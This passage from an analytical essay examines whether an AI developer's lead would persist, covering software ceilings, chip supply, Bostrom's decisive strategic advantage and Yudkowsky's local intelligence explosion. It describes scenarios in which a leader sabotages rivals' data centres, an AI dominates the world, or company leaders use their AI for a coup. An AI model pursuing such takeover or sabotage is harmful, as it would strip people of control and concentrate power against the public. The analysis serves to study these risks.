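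Both papers assume that software and hardware keep improving for everyone, so they don't describe developers at a fixed ceiling. If software stopped improving and chips stayed fixed, the meek developer would stop catching up. On the 2025 formula, a developer with twice the chips would permanently have about 10% less avoidable loss, and one with ten times the chips would have about 30% less. If the length of task that a model can complete rises in proportion as its error rate falls, these developers could complete tasks only 11% and 43% longer, respectively. However, the formula describes how well models predict human text and may not hold for superhuman research.

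Fogelson and colleagues point out that if a contract goes to whichever model performs best, the leader can win every time, however small its advantage. In chess, by contrast, larger computers can still improve, but a cheap phone already beats any person, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a better program. Some dangerous abilities may work like chess, since a model that helps people make biological weapons does much of its harm once it is just good enough to guide a novice through the process. For such abilities, limiting a rival's chips would delay the danger but not prevent it.

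### A temporary lead can have permanent effects

The most serious objection to the convergence argument is that the race may end while the leader is ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a 2020 summary of its fifth chapter, a lead of months could be enough for the first strongly superintelligent machine to deal with potential competitors and become a singleton, a single power with no rivals. Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines as enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. The review's author had earlier argued that a comparatively gradual transition could produce this advantage, but the review says that one of the main arguments for that claim was flawed.

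A leader might be able to stay ahead without dominating the world, by stopping its rival's feedback loop of software improvement. It could, for instance, sabotage the rival's data centres or persuade a government to close them. A rival that never reached the ceiling would not catch up, even if the leader's advantage had been expected to be brief.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares two extremes. In a local explosion, a few secretive projects build systems so different that they can't use each other's improvements. One project finds an algorithm that lets its system improve itself rapidly, and the system's abilities jump late in the process. A rival that was seven days behind is now so far behind that the leader can shut it down. In a global explosion, many similar systems trade improvements. An innovation is worth more sold to everyone than kept for private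 use, and those who fall behind can buy knowledge cheaply.

His main test is whether improvements spread. Knowledge leads to more knowledge, but the most advanced country isn't pulling ever further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China, for example, was growing at about 8% a year when Australia was growing at 3%. Our ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because the genetic improvements to their brains could not spread to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected very large returns from self-improvement. If a simple trick led to superintelligence in five seconds, nobody else would find it in the same five seconds. He also cited the diversity of AI designs, but conceded that shared code had sped up progress in chess programs.

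Some of this is out of date. Nearly all leading systems are now transformers, so an improvement to one is more likely to work in another. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also considers a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computation is limited and training a new model takes about three months. On the figures used here, a seven-day lead amounts to at most 1.2 orders of magnitude. But secrecy has increased since 2013, and a three-month lead could still amount to nearly seven orders of magnitude. Forethought warns that a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in a single country or company, and that the leaders of such a company might use its AI to carry out a coup.

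Nobody knows how many orders of magnitude of lead would be decisive. The leader's advantage is greatest in design and planning, but it would still need time to build anything. If returns hold until the end, it is more than four orders of magnitude ahead for less than three months. That may be enough time for a cyberattack, but it is hardly enough to build and deploy an army of robots. The leader would also have to trust its new AI with the attack after very little testing.

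Caution slows a developer down. Yudkowsky expected a project that proves each self-modification safe to be at a serious disadvantage against one that doesn't. If a careful leader improves its AI at half the rival's speed, it loses a three-month lead after six months. A developer that wants to use its lead to work on safety therefore needs either a large lead or a slow rival.

### Turning software into chips

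A leader could also use its better AI to get more and better chips, which would raise its own ceiling. Forethought estimates that better chip technology could eventually add about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, and making more chips could add about five more. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and that share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as much computation without better chips. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

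Once companies reach the ceiling for a fixed stock of chips, they can therefore still compete by adding more chips, but this is slower. According to Forethought, it takes months to bring new technology into a chip factory, many more months to make the chips, and years to build a factory. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all control parts of the supply chain, so even a company with excellent software can't expand production alone. In the example where the leader and the rival have equal chips and returns hold steady, the rival reaches the ceiling only three months after the leader, probably before many of the leader's new chips exist.

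Chips that already exist are faster to obtain. Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), guessed that about a tenth of high-end AI chips were available to rent at any one time. A leader with a very profitable AI could outbid others for these, and perhaps buy whole data centres. On the figures above, doubling its chips would make its research about 1.5 times as fast, so a few months' lead in earning money could become a lead in research speed. Governments and cloud companies could refuse to sell, but only once they noticed what was happening.

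The value of a head start in the second race depends on how fast chip stocks grow. A three-month head start gives the leader only 19% more chips if stocks double every year, but eight times as many if they double every month. In one scenario Forethought describes, a software explosion of six orders of magnitude or more improves technology so much that the delays in making chips shrink before software progress slows. The rival might then reach the old ceiling just as the leader was moving well beyond it.

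### Unequal gains from the same algorithms

Scale-dependent algorithms favour whoever has more chips. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, past algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. If a new design improved on the transformer as the transformer improved on the LSTM, a developer with ten times the chips would be 24 times ahead, measured in today's effective compute. After two such changes, it would be about 85 times ahead.

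These figures are larger partly because they measure how much computation the smaller developer would seem to lack if both developers still used the old design. With the new design, the smaller developer still needs only ten times as many chips to match the leader. The difference in ability may still be larger, because a given ratio of chips produces more improvement when the scaling curve is steeper. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that scale-dependence doesn't change which measures converge in the long run. It could still give the smaller developer a lower ceiling than its share of chips suggests. Scale-dependence makes no difference for developers with equal numbers of chips.

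A gap in computing power might matter more for finding algorithms than for using them, since some algorithms show their advantage only in large tests. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips could miss a design that it had enough chips to use.

### Rivals that find different software

A shared ceiling limits what rivals could achieve, but they still have to discover the software that reaches it. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of what would happen to an early lead in human-level AI. The first view is that rivals would invest, imitate and reallocate their resources until the lead eroded, as it did with earlier technologies, so only the speed of the erosion is uncertain. The second is that AI is different enough from those technologies to let the leader entrench itself and limit its rival's ability to compete.

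Trade secrets could help entrench a lead. Fogelson and colleagues mention private data, unpublished algorithms and improvements that suit only one company's combination of models and hardware. They argue that a rival still catches up on any bounded measure as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. But shared progress does stop at a ceiling. A rival without an algorithm that improves efficiency 100-fold would then stay that far behind until it learned the secret or discovered something as good.

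Rivals may well rediscover each other's algorithms. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced the algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypotheses. Cannell expects rival teams to explore much the same designs, and considers a sudden, huge advantage for one of them unlikely. A rival that runs its own loop has millions of researchers, and once it knows an ability is possible, it has a good idea where to look. But parallel discovery is most likely for ideas that follow from what everyone already knows. Byrnes's undiscovered brain-like algorithm could be an exception, because it would depart from the methods that current developers share. If it also let one gaming card train human-level AI, a company with a large data centre could make enormous use of it before anyone else learned of it.

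### Slow progress near the top

The last objection is that nobody may reach the ceiling, but rivals can draw close to each other without reaching it. In the median version of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, getting three quarters of the way there takes 83 years, while the equal developers in the example are almost level after two years. A slowdown long before the ceiling brings them together even sooner. If returns collapse after two orders of magnitude, as the earlier comparison of paths assumed, a rival three months behind trails by at most 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the gap falls to 0.1 by the end of the first year.

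Such a tie is less secure than one at the ceiling, because much better software is still possible and either developer could find it. A private discovery as large as the n-gram hints in the NanoGPT speedrun would open a gap of 0.8 orders of magnitude between two equal developers with slow loops. The gap would grow if the discovery made further discoveries easier.
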